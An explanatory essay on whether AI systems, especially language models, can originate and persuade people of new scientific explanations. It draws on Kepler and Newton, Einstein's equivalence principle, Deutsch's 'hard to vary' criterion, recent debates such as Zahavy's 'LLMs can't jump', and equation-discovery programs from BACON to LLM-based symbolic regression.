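# Can AI Produce New Scientific Explanations and Persuade Others of Them?

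## What a scientific explanation is, and what it means for an AI to originate one

A scientific explanation is an account of why something happens. It usually names a mechanism or principle, and people can use it to predict what would happen in cases nobody has yet observed. People proposed nearly all of science's current explanations, but artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to propose hypotheses too, and to argue for them in ordinary prose. This raises the questions of whether such a system can originate an explanation, how anyone would establish that the explanation is right, and why people would believe it.

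Most of the systems discussed here are language models. A language model is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) that engineers train to predict text. They give it a passage, compare its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjust the numbers to make its predictions more accurate. Usually they then train it further to follow instructions and to reason through problems in steps. An agent is a language model set up to act over many steps with tools such as a search engine, a programming environment or laboratory instruments. It might search for papers, write a simulation, read the result and run another.

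### Predicting the planets and explaining them

It is possible to predict where Mars will be on a given night without explaining why it will be there. Babylonian astronomers could make a fairly accurate prediction from old records alone by looking up where Mars had been 79 years earlier, because it returns to nearly the same place after that time.

A law is a regular relation between quantities or conditions, and it may hold without anyone knowing why. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus. He also found that the square of a planet's year (T) is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun (r), so T² = k r³, with the same k for every planet. Kepler's laws also cover planets discovered after his time, but they don't explain why k is the same for all of them or what would change it.

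Isaac Newton's theory of gravity explained why. Any two bodies attract each other with a force F = G m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In the simplest case, a planet of mass m moves in a circular orbit. Keeping it on the circle requires a force of 4π²mr/T², and the sun, of mass M, pulls it with a force of GMm/r². Setting the two equal gives T² = (4π²/GM) r³, which is Kepler's law with k = 4π²/GM. The planet's mass cancels, so k is the same for every planet. Because k depends on the sun's mass, the theory also covers cases that Kepler's laws leave open. For example, a planet at the same distance from a sun four times as heavy would have a year half as long. Jupiter's moons follow the same rule with a different k, from which astronomers can calculate Jupiter's mass. A theory is a connected set of laws and explanations, like this one,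 that covers a range of cases.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used this piece of history to test a neural network. They simulated ten million solar systems, wrote each one out as a sequence of coordinates, and trained a transformer (the network design behind most language models) to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its outputs. If the network had learned something like Newton's law, the formula should have been m₁m₂/r². Instead, the program found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five left out the distance between the bodies. The same program found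 the correct law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

Using simplified orbits, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) later showed in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure was partly due to design. They gave their transformers continuous coordinates, added noise during training so that small errors would not compound, and varied how many past positions the network could use. With a hundred positions, the network's internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly, while with only two it encoded the gravitational force almost exactly and the ellipse poorly. The network that encoded the ellipse predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less affected by noise. Anyone who judged the two by their predictions alone would therefore have picked the one that did not encode the force. Liu and colleagues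 conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for scientific understanding.

It would overstate the result to credit the second network with Newton's explanation, though. The researchers chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equation, in which the present position and the one before it determine the next. They found the force inside the network because they knew to look for it. They also acknowledge that the network never produced an equation, which matters because an explanation is hard to criticise or pass on if nobody can state it.

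### Induction, deduction and abduction

Philosophers distinguish three kinds of reasoning used to get from observations to a theory. Induction generalises from cases. A commuter whose bus has come late every Monday for three months concludes that it runs late on Mondays. Deduction works out what must be true if other things are true. If the library shuts at six and it is now half past seven, the library is shut. Abduction means inventing a hypothesis that would explain a puzzling fact. Someone comes home to a puddle on the kitchen floor and supposes that the dishwasher has leaked.

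A person who sees a puddle and guesses that the dishwasher leaked is proposing a cause they haven't observed. Abduction is powerful because it allows this step, but it is unsafe for the same reason, since a spilled glass would explain the water just as well. To choose between the two explanations, the person deduces that if the dishwasher leaked, the floor underneath it will be wet, and then looks. Newton's gravity is the same kind of hypothesis on a much larger scale, since it proposes a force between the sun and Mars that nobody sees.

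Scholars disagree about how much of science rests on induction, which Aristotle defined as "argument from the particular to the universal". The physicist David Deutsch (2015), in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, cites this definition and gives induction no role in science. In his account, which follows the philosopher Karl Popper, people guess at explanations and then look for flaws in them, using observations only to criticise the guesses and not to produce them. Bayesians hold instead that a rational person gives each theory a degree of belief and revises it by the rules of probability as evidence arrives, so evidence can support a theory as well as count against it.

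This dispute matters for AI because training a network to predict text looks very much like induction on an enormous scale. If Deutsch is right, no amount of generalising will produce an explanation. The system would need a further step, and several writers have argued that language models cannot take it. A defender of induction can reply that induction involves more than extending one series of numbers. A learner whose data covers planets, falling stones and tides has much more evidence to use, and the shortest summary of that data may be one that states their common cause.

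### Hard to vary

Many wrong accounts fit the facts, so a good explanation has to do more than fit them. In his TEDGlobal talk *A new way to explain explanation*, Deutsch (2009) argued that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. He considered the popular criterion of testability too weak, since a crank who announces that the sun will go out next Tuesday has made a testable prediction.

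His example is the seasons. In the Greek myth, Hades, god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone, goddess of spring, and releases her under a marriage contract that makes her return to him every year. While she is with him, her mother Demeter, goddess of the earth, grieves and makes the world cold. The myth is testable because if Demeter's grief causes winter, winter must come everywhere at once. A report that Australia is warm while Greece is cold would refute it.

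But the myth would explain the seasons just as well with different details. In a version Deutsch offers, Persephone escaped rather than being released, and each spring she takes revenge by cooling the underworld and venting its heat to the surface, which makes summer. This fits the same facts but gives nearly the opposite cause. If the Greeks had learned that Australia's seasons are the reverse of theirs, they could have said that Demeter banishes the heat from her surroundings into the other hemisphere, and kept the rest of the myth.

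The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, by about 23½ degrees according to National Geographic, so each hemisphere tips towards the sun for half the year and away from it for the other half. Every part of this explanation helps account for the seasons. People know independently of the seasons that a surface tilted away from a source of heat warms less, and that a spinning ball in space keeps its axis pointing the same way. The tilt also explains why the sun's height changes over the year, and it implies that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons. Deutsch points out that if observers had found the same seasons in both hemispheres at the same time, the theory's defenders "would have had nowhere to go".

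Being hard to vary is different from being simple, though the two overlap because details that explain nothing are easy to swap. "A wizard did it" is about as simple as a theory can be, yet it can be adapted to fit anything. Deutsch puts forecasts that a statistical trend will continue in the same class when they don't explain what drives the trend.

The criterion has limits, some of which he acknowledges. The 2015 paper lists three signs of a bad explanation: it seems not to account for the facts, it seems to conflict with explanations that are otherwise good, or it could easily stretch to cover anything. He gives no scale for measuring these, so two competent people may disagree about a case. He also distinguishes bad explanations from false ones. A theory's truth never changes, but its quality as an explanation depends on what else people know at the time, and a good explanation can even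 be less true than a bad one. Newton's theory of gravity was the best explanation of the planets' motions for two centuries, but physicists now regard it as strictly false, though very accurate for most purposes. So a machine could produce an explanation that is hard to vary and still wrong.

### What counts as new

An AI can recite an explanation without having originated it. Any current language model can explain the seasons, because the explanation appears thousands of times in its training text. An explanation can be "new" in several senses, and claims about AI discovery often conflate them.

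An idea can be new to the system that produces it, meaning that the system worked it out instead of retrieving it. A schoolchild who proves Pythagoras' theorem unaided has worked out the proof, even though the theorem is ancient. A model can also work out an idea that was in its training text, because training does not store every passage in a form that the model can reproduce. However, it is difficult to tell from outside whether a model worked out an idea or retrieved it.

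In a stricter sense, an AI originates an idea only if the idea was absent from its training data. People may still know the idea well. It may have been published after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends) or deliberately excluded from the data. One proposal, for example, is to train a model only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity. Anyone claiming that an AI originated an idea in this sense has to show that neither the answer nor a strong hint of it slipped into the training data.

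A result can also be new to humanity, which is what people normally mean by a discovery. Nobody has read everything, so a result can look new to every expert in a field even though it appears in a forgotten paper that the model trained on.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has had this last sense in mind. In September 2025 Fortune (2025) reported his view that within another couple of years AI could plausibly make discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own". A year later, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he told customers at a preview of the company's Astra model that he expected it to be the first that "actually invents new things in a way that matters". Such an invention need not be an explanation, since it could be a drug that works for reasons nobody knows.

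### Having reasons and being persuaded

Good reason to believe a claim comes from evidence and arguments, such as tests the claim could have failed but passed. People can be persuaded without good reason, as were the Greeks who believed the myth of Persephone. A capable language model could write a moving case that the Earth's axial tilt causes the seasons, and another that Persephone's revenge does, but the quality of the prose would not help a reader decide which to believe.

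Still, being persuaded is sometimes evidence. Most people who accept the axial tilt heard about it from a teacher and could not reconstruct the argument. They are reasonable to accept it, because teachers are rarely wrong about such things. Being persuaded is evidence for a claim if the persuader succeeds more often with true claims than with false ones. By Bayes' rule, a listener who is convinced should multiply the odds that the claim is true by the chance of being convinced if it is true, divided by the chance of being convinced if it is false. If an AI convinces 80% of listeners when it is right and 20% when it is wrong, a convinced listener should multiply the odds by four. If it convinces 80% either way, the ratio is one and the odds should stay the same.

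Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer, in Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), compare a very capable AI to an alien species that arrives with all its knowledge. They argue that people would still have to learn what the aliens know, which might take generations, and that science aims at understanding as well as useful solutions. On that view, a correct theory that no person can follow would leave much of the work of science undone.

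### Altman's question to Deutsch

On 24 September 2025 Altman was at the publisher Axel Springer's Berlin headquarters to collect an award. According to telecomlive's *Would that be enough to convince you*, Axel Springer's Mathias Döpfner asked him on stage for his favourite book. Altman named Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, and Döpfner surprised him by bringing in Deutsch live from Oxford. Deutsch has long maintained that intelligence means creating knowledge, and that brute-force training alone will not produce it.

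Altman put a hypothetical case to Deutsch, which Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it...* quotes at length. In a few years, a model called GPT-8 works out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics. It can tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it was thinking about and why it chose to work on that one. Its output still looks like any language model's, but the solution is real. Altman asked whether this would convince Deutsch that the model was generally intelligent, with the breadth of a human mind. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch replied, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

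Deutsch accepted this test without predicting that anything would pass it, and he has told The Spectator Australia that existing language models are not the way to general intelligence. The story matters a great deal to him. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him describing human thinking as primarily a matter of "choosing motivations", whereas a program turns a prompt into an output. Science, too, begins with somebody seeing a problem. If a model solved quantum gravity because a physicist had posed the problem and steered it past the dead ends, it would have a weaker claim to having originated the explanation.

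A model's story of how it reached a result is also easier to fake than the result itself, because the story is more generated text and may be fluent but wrong about what went on in the computation. Windows Central raises a different objection, that solving one problem in physics would not show mastery of other subjects. That is a fair point about general intelligence, but a system could originate one good explanation without being generally intelligent.

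Altman's case also assumes that the model "really did solve it", which would be the hardest thing to know. In his 2015 paper, Deutsch noted that quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other, so at least one must be false, yet he expected both to pass every experiment proposed at the time. So there might be no quick way to test an AI's new theory of quantum gravity against the old ones, and the AI might be a very articulate advocate for it. Physicists would face three questions that apply to any explanation from a machine. Can an AI system generate a new explanation, and by what method? How can anyone check that the explanation is right, and that it is new? And how well can the system persuade people, or other AIs, whether or not the explanation is right?

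## Whether a language model can make a conceptual leap

Some scientific ideas go beyond what the data or existing theories required. Several researchers argue that language models cannot come up with such ideas, however well they summarise and apply what people already know.

### Einstein's falling observer

Much of the recent debate concerns *LLMs can't jump* (2026), a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. Zahavy argues that large language models (LLMs) have mastered induction and are quickly getting better at deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. The "jump" comes from a letter in which Einstein sketched how a scientist leaps from experience to axioms, or starting principles, then deduces their consequences and checks them against experience.

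Zahavy's example is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity was very successful. Its only known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. But the theory contained an odd coincidence. A body's inertial mass (how hard it is to accelerate) equals its gravitational mass (how strongly gravity pulls on it). The theory doesn't require them to be equal, but all bodies fall at the same rate only if they are. Newton confirmed the equality to about one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later confirmed it to about one part in a billion.

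Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates steadily through empty space. When the physicist lets go of two objects, the floor catches up with both at once, so they seem to fall together, just as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that within a small region gravity and acceleration are the same thing, which physicists call the equivalence principle. It explains why gravitational and inertial mass are equal, which had looked like a coincidence. It also predicts that gravity bends light, because a beam crossing the accelerating box would seem to curve downwards. Astronomers measured this bending only after Einstein had finished the theory.

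Some AI researchers, notably Jürgen Schmidhuber, think of discovery as compression, a search for the shortest description that reproduces the data. Zahavy replies that in 1907, when Einstein proposed the equivalence principle, there was almost nothing left to compress. Training only reduces a network's prediction errors, and a network that had already found Newton's laws would have had almost no error left, so training would not have led it to a new theory of space and time. Einstein could not have deduced the equivalence principle either, since it was one of the new theory's premises. Zahavy thinks it came from bodily experience, because Einstein knew what it feels like to fall and to be pushed. Zahavy therefore proposes giving AI systems "world models", simulated environments where they could, for example, cut an elevator's cable and see what happens.

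Zahavy concedes that a current model starting from Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. It might even avoid the mistake Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann made in 1913, when they rejected nearly correct equations and lost two years. He also accepts that an AI could notice that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the constant speed of light.

That last concession weakens the argument about compression. A learner that had to compress all of physics, not just the planets' positions, would have found two theories that didn't fit together and an unexplained equality. Zahavy anticipates part of this and answers that general relativity looks simple only in hindsight, and that a system seeking short descriptions might have preferred to add Vulcan. But astronomers looked for Vulcan and never found it, so a system that tested its additions would have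 had a reason to drop it.

Lacking a body may not be what keeps a language model from making a conceptual leap, either. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point to Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light only in units of E = hν, where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant. Classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate infinite energy, nearly all of it at high frequencies. On Planck's assumption, a high-frequency unit needs more energy than the object's heat usually provides, so the total stays finite. No bodily sensation suggested that assumption to him. Balani and Panda go too far in claiming that Planck had no dataset to compress, since he had new measurements from Berlin and found a formula that fitted them weeks before he could derive it.

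Balani and Panda still think that language models cannot make a conceptual leap, because nothing forces a model to give up a rule when it fails. They cite results in which models' accuracy fell from 100% to 17% on harder causal problems, while the spread of their outputs barely changed. These results are a good reason not to let a model grade its own answers, but a failed experiment can provide outside pressure to give up a rule.

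They also report a reply to Zahavy by Zheng-Xin, who notes that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a different, largely deductive route. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory and treated gravity as the effect of a massless particle. But Feynman knew which equations he was looking for, and quantum field theory did not exist in 1907.

*Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 received a diagram from a theory about the lasting displacement that gravitational waves leave behind. Its instructions were to search the web for similar-looking images and check their sources for ways to improve the theory. The model picked out a drawing convention that astronomers also use in maps of weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by matter in front of them. It proposed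 that the two fields use the same mathematics, wrote out which quantities correspond, and checked that the central operators agree up to a constant factor.

A person had supplied the search strategy, and nobody has independently replicated the checks. The match is also purely mathematical, so it doesn't explain why anything happens. Farmer offers it only as a counterexample to the claim that a system without a body can never make such a connection. One case is enough to refute that claim, if it counts as abduction. The equivalence principle similarly equates two things that people had treated as separate.

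*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tests whether models can abandon the answer that comes most naturally. In the simplest type of puzzle, one input leads to one output through a hidden middle stage, and the model has to say what is in the middle. The natural answer is a single element. The researchers then limit the middle stage to at most three elements and require an operation on them that changes at least one of them, undoes itself when repeated, and leaves the element that the input leads to unchanged. The only solution is three elements, one that stays fixed and two that swap places.

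Without the conditions, three of the fourteen models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials of the main version. Given the conditions, the same three found the correct structure in 159 of 162 trials. So these models abandon a default answer once something rules it out. But the researchers supplied the conditions, whereas Einstein had to think of the equivalence principle himself.

### Believing ahead of the evidence

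Einstein had little evidence, but sometimes the evidence seems to count against an idea that turns out to be right. Felin and Holweg (2024) call this a "data-belief asymmetry" in *Theory Is All You Need*, with powered flight as their main example. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly and concluded that people never would. The physicist Lord Kelvin declared heavier-than-air flying machines impossible. In 1903, after Samuel Langley's attempts failed in public, the New York Times estimated that success would take one to ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

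Felin and Holweg argue that anyone who matched their beliefs to this evidence would never have tried. The Wrights had a theory of the problem, which they divided into lift, propulsion and steering, and they used it to decide which experiments to run. A language model, by contrast, reflects past text. Felin and Holweg imagine one trained on everything written by 1633. They think it would have called Galileo delusional for holding that the Earth goes round the sun, because most texts put the Earth at the centre. It would have been more likely to endorse Tycho Brahe's popular astrology. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) likewise argues that a common falsehood can be a more probable output than a rare truth.

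This may well be right about the model's most probable answer, but a model's probabilities depend on what it is asked. If asked for the best case for a moving Earth, the 1633 model could have drawn on Copernicus, Kepler's laws and Galileo's telescope observations. A system can propose a hypothesis without believing it. Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they chose the example of flight with hindsight. Many people have held beliefs against the evidence and been wrong, and the Wrights differed from them by building things that could fail.

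Felin and Holweg also argue that models merely repeat the words of reasoning, citing evidence that models did worse when researchers slightly reworded famous puzzles. That evidence is from 2024 or earlier. Zahavy, also a sceptic, notes that a system called Aristotle has since produced verified solutions to open research questions. Felin and Holweg allow in a footnote that future AI might reproduce the kinds of human reasoning they describe.

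A harder version of their objection concerns what the data leaves out. In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta gives the example of William Farr, who found that deaths in London's 1849 cholera outbreak fell with height above the Thames. Farr thought that bad air gathered in low places, but low districts were also closer to the contaminated river. A system trained on his tables could have predicted the next outbreak's worst districts without inferring that a waterborne microbe caused the disease, because nobody had recorded one. A person with only those tables would not have found the cause either. The physician John Snow, who suspected the water, investigated which company supplied each household. An AI would need the same freedom to collect new data.

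### Consensus answers and new questions

A model that can propose unpopular ideas may still rarely do so because of what its training rewards. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in *The Einstein AI model* (2025) that current trends lead to "a country of yes-men on servers". He had been a straight-A student who could predict his exam questions, and was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher who struggled to question what he had learned. In his view, the tests that AI companies compete on reward the skill that made him a good student, because they consist of very hard questions with known answers.

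Wolf also considers move 37, which surprised expert players when Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played it in 2016. He regards it as a brilliant solution to a problem already defined by the rules of Go, and says the equivalent of Einstein's achievement would be to invent the game itself.

Matthew Ginsberg, who works at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, made a similar argument to physicists in Denver in March 2026. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports him as saying that LLMs "generate the consensus response to hard questions", while physicists are at their best when they give a different one. He called asking questions "100% our domain", at least so far. Another speaker, Matthew Schwartz of Harvard, predicted that LLMs would surpass human intelligence within five years. Both men said that AI may learn to ask good questions within a decade, so Ginsberg's objection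 applies to present systems.

Wolf's is too, since he says models won't produce revolutions "until we find a way to incentivize them" to question what they know. Engineers choose the reward and can change it, but deciding what to reward is harder, because nobody knows how good a question is until someone has made progress on it. But some good questions have a recognisable form, such as a contradiction between two successful theories, and Zahavy grants that an AI could search the literature for such contradictions.

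### Rearranging existing text

Deutsch objects to the direction of LLMs, which is more basic than the reward. In an interview for Sana's *The beginning of infinity*, he called that direction "almost the opposite" of general intelligence, though he said LLMs are very useful and that he writes perhaps twice as fast with them. He doesn't think the brain has special hardware, since any universal computer can run the same programs as any other. He thinks computers lack a program whose principle nobody yet understands. He compares creative thought to gardening, in which people keep conjecturing what the garden should be while they work on it.

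Some of Deutsch's followers go further and argue that language models only remix their training text, which is different from creating an explanation. Their example is Darwin's theory of evolution, which was not contained in a dataset of beak measurements.

"Rearranging" is too broad a term, because every scientific paper rearranges words that existed before it. As Djajadikerta notes, Darwin took ideas from Charles Lyell's geology and the notion of competition for scarce resources from Thomas Malthus's economics. Planck reluctantly borrowed Ludwig Boltzmann's method of calculating entropy by counting the possible arrangements of atoms. A follower of Deutsch can reasonably answer that Darwin and Planck were trying to solve a problem and threw away combinations that didn't solve it. But the difference then lies in choosing problems and criticising guesses rather than in rearrangement, and people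 can check whether an AI system does those things.

Floridi and colleagues (2025) doubt that a model's hypotheses come from abduction. As Balani and Panda summarise this view, LLMs have a "stochastic core" and only an "abductive appearance". The training text already contains people's explanations, so a model can produce a plausible one without having noticed anything puzzling. This argument is less persuasive when the model's explanation doesn't resemble one in that text.

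*The Novelty Horizon H_N* also argues that a model cannot plan or backtrack within a single forward pass, the computation that produces one fragment of text. But each pass uses the text produced so far, so over many passes a model can write down a guess, find the mistake and start again.

### Generating many ideas and testing them

A language model can find a good idea to which it assigns a low probability if it makes enough attempts and something can recognise the idea as good. Suppose the tomato plants in a greenhouse droop every Thursday, and the grower asks a model why. The model chooses its words partly at random, so it gives different answers if the grower asks again. In most answers, it suggests heat, a fungus or too much water. In about one in a thousand, it suggests that a delivery van idles next to the air intake on Wednesday evenings, and that ethylene in the exhaust makes the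 leaves droop.

The grower collects 1,000 answers and uses a program to discard every one that conflicts with the greenhouse's records. If overwatering were to blame, the log would show extra watering on Wednesdays, and it doesn't. If the van is to blame, the plants nearest the intake should droop most, and no plants should have drooped in the week when the van was at the garage.

Each answer has a 0.999 chance of missing the van. If the answers are independent, the chance that all 1,000 miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. So the grower has about a 63% chance of getting the right explanation at least once. With 3,000 answers, the chance is about 95%. In general, an idea with probability p per attempt appears at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

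Repeated attempts don't help much if the idea is rare enough. If each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it, 1,000 attempts have only about a one-in-a-million chance. They help more if the test can also recognise partial progress. Say an idea takes three steps, each with a probability of one in a hundred. Guessing all three at once would take a million attempts on average, but guessing them one at a time, and keeping each correct step, would take about 300. Einstein had no test that could recognise partial progress in his early steps, and this is the strongest part of Zahavy's argument.

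The test also has to reliably reject wrong answers. If one in 1,000 answers is correct on average, and the test mistakenly passes 1% of the wrong ones, about ten wrong answers will pass out of every 1,000. A second, independent test with the same error rate would cut the expected number to about 0.1.

Engineers can also train a model on the outcome of such tests. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, a program scores the results, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. An idea that the model once produced in one of a thousand attempts can become common. The score depends on whether the attempt worked, not on whether it resembles anything a person wrote. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess this way by playing against itself. It started with only the rules and reached a superhuman level within a day. The grandmaster Peter Heine Nielsen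 compared its play to that of a superior species landing on Earth.

Djajadikerta, who uses this example, warns that science is different because nobody knows the rule for picking the winning theory. Early on, Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's rival theory explained the known experiments about equally well. Simplicity is not a reliable guide either. J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" model pictured the atom as electrons scattered through a sphere of positive charge. It was simple and matched what people knew, but it was wrong. Some automated research systems judge their own ideas with simulated peer review, which tends to favour ideas that fit existing science. In the greenhouse example, that would be like asking another language model which explanation sounds most plausible. It would probably choose overwatering, which would waste the 1,000 attempts.

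### Which disagreements a test could settle

Zahavy's argument implies that a current language model limited to what people knew in 1907 would not arrive at the equivalence principle. Felin and Holweg's argument implies that a model limited to what people knew in 1633 would side against Galileo. Researchers have begun training models only on old text, so both predictions are testable in principle, though it matters whether the model gets one attempt or many thousands.

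Farmer points out that if abduction requires a body, no system that works only with text and images should ever find a genuine match between two fields. He proposes a test with thirty diagrams, including decoys that look alike but differ in their mathematics. Balani and Panda predict that any transformer whose weights stay fixed while it runs will fail, however large it is. They also cite a test by Sun and Saparov in which models produced good hypotheses about simple made-up worlds but did much worse as the worlds became more complex. That decline is weak evidence for a missing mechanism, since a more capable model might decline only at greater complexity. Wolf's and Ginsberg's claims are testable too, but only for models trained as they are today. Wolf suggests testing a model on a discovery too recent to be in its training data and seeing whether it starts to generate the right questions.

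The claims that models only rearrange text, or only appear to perform abduction, are about how models work. Suppose a model produced an explanation of dark matter that was new, hard to vary and successful in every test. Someone who holds that models only appear to perform abduction could accept and use the explanation without changing their view, because they use "abduction" for a certain process inside the thinker, while others use it for the result. The choice of meaning affects how much credit the machine deserves, but not whether its explanation is right. Deutsch's position is partly about process. He told Sana that the sign of general intelligence would be a theory of how it works and would not be found in the machine, yet he accepted Altman's quantum gravity test.

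Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* that claims of new science from LLMs are hard to refute, because outsiders cannot search the training data to see whether the idea was already there.

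## Finding laws in data

Programs were searching for scientific laws decades before language models existed. Finding laws in data is easier to automate than a conceptual leap, because a program can immediately test any formula against the data and measure how far off it is. A falling error therefore shows partial progress, which Einstein could not recognise in his own search.

### How equation discovery works

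In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of a formula, such as the straight line y = ax + b, and a computer finds the values of a and b that best fit the data. In symbolic regression, also called equation discovery, the computer looks for the form as well.

A person gives the program a table of measurements, with a column for each variable, and a list of operations such as addition, multiplication and square roots. The program combines these into formulas and checks how closely each formula's predictions match the measurements in every row. Then it changes the better formulas and tests the new versions. It can't try every formula, because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length.

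A long enough formula can fit every point in the table, including the measurement errors, and still be badly wrong between the points. So the program penalises length as well as error. A simple version is score = error + λ × length, where length is the number of symbols, and the program chooses the formula with the lowest score. If λ is 0.01, five extra symbols improve the score only if they cut the error by more than 0.05.

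### Kepler's third law from three planets

BACON, a program that Pat Langley began developing in the late 1970s, relied on a few rules of thumb. If two quantities rose together, it computed their ratio. If one rose while the other fell, it computed their product. If a quantity stayed the same in every row of data, it reported a law.

The table applies these rules to three planets. D is the planet's average distance from the sun in astronomical units (Earth's distance is 1), and P is the length of its year in Earth years.

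| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them and gets D³/P², which is almost exactly 1 for all three planets. The program reports that D³ = P², which is Kepler's third law.

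A program has to allow some tolerance, because Jupiter's value is 1.001. It would attribute the difference from 1 to measurement error, but most of the difference is real. The sun moves slightly as a planet circles it, and Newton's theory accounts for this by replacing the sun's mass in the formula with the sum of the two masses. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the sun's mass, so its value should be about 1.001.

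The example also starts after Kepler had done most of his work. The astronomer Tycho Brahe had recorded directions in the sky, not distances. *Why aren't there more AlphaFolds?* describes how Kepler, helped by his belief that the planets orbit the sun, used trigonometry to turn Brahe's records into six data points, one per planet.

In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha tested whether a language model could work out the shape of planetary orbits from observations. He simulated 30 years of sightings of a sun and a Mars-like planet, removed the labels, and told ChatGPT Pro that the numbers came from a "nanocircuit" experiment. After 67 minutes, the model had tried a combination of two circles, which amounts to planets circling the sun, but never reached ellipses. This was a single trial with a misleading prompt, and Panchekha concedes that he may have made the task too hard.

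### From BACON to language models

Later programs could search many more formulas. AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, fits a neural network to the data and uses it to look for simplifications, such as two variables that affect the result only through their difference. It recovered equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. PySR, by Miles Cranmer, imitates evolution. It randomly changes the formulas in a population, swaps parts between them and keeps the ones that score well.

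Language models add knowledge of what scientific formulas tend to look like. In *LLM-SR* (2024), a model writes each formula as a short program, and ordinary numerical methods fit the constants. *LLM-SR* also found that models had probably memorised many of the Feynman equations, so a high score on those may show only recall. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) therefore offers 239 problems that are harder to solve from memory, some of them familiar equations rewritten in unfamiliar forms. On those rewritten equations, *InsightSR* (2026) raised the best result from about 50% to 80%, though this score measures numerical accuracy, not whether the formula is correct.

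Language models may be more useful for steering a search for formulas than for writing the formulas themselves. In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026), a model that only steered PySR's search had a higher average score on the Feynman equations than PySR alone or a model that wrote its own formulas. It also processed about a fifth as much text as the formula-writing model. But the averages were close, and individual scores varied widely.

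### When the best fit is the wrong formula

*AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021) combines symbolic regression with a program that checks formulas against background theory. For Kepler's third law, the theory is a list of axioms covering gravity, circular motion and the centre of mass. One check extends a variable's range to ten times beyond the data and tests whether the formula departs from what the axioms imply.

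On data from pairs of stars orbiting each other, the best-fitting formula was never more than 0.15% off, but it was nonsense. It was a string of terms that began 1/(d²m₁²) + 1/(dm₂²), where d is the distance between the stars and m₁ and m₂ are their masses, and it failed the check for all three variables. Another candidate, P = √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)), fit less well, with errors of up to 0.53%, but it passed all three checks and is almost exactly the true law for the orbital period P.

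Current language models have the same problem. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen of them on 118 problems from ongoing research. They scored each formula the models produced for its fit to withheld data and, separately, for whether it respected constraints from the scientific literature. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one also scored higher on the constraints only 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% expected by chance. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

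The researchers also added new terms to published formulas and let the models run simulated experiments to find the altered law. GPT-6 recovered the whole law in 42% of cases, more than any other model. For the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light fades as it passes through a substance, all fourteen models found the familiar formula, but none found all the added terms. These runs used a medium reasoning setting and at most 30 steps, so they don't show the limit of what the models can do.

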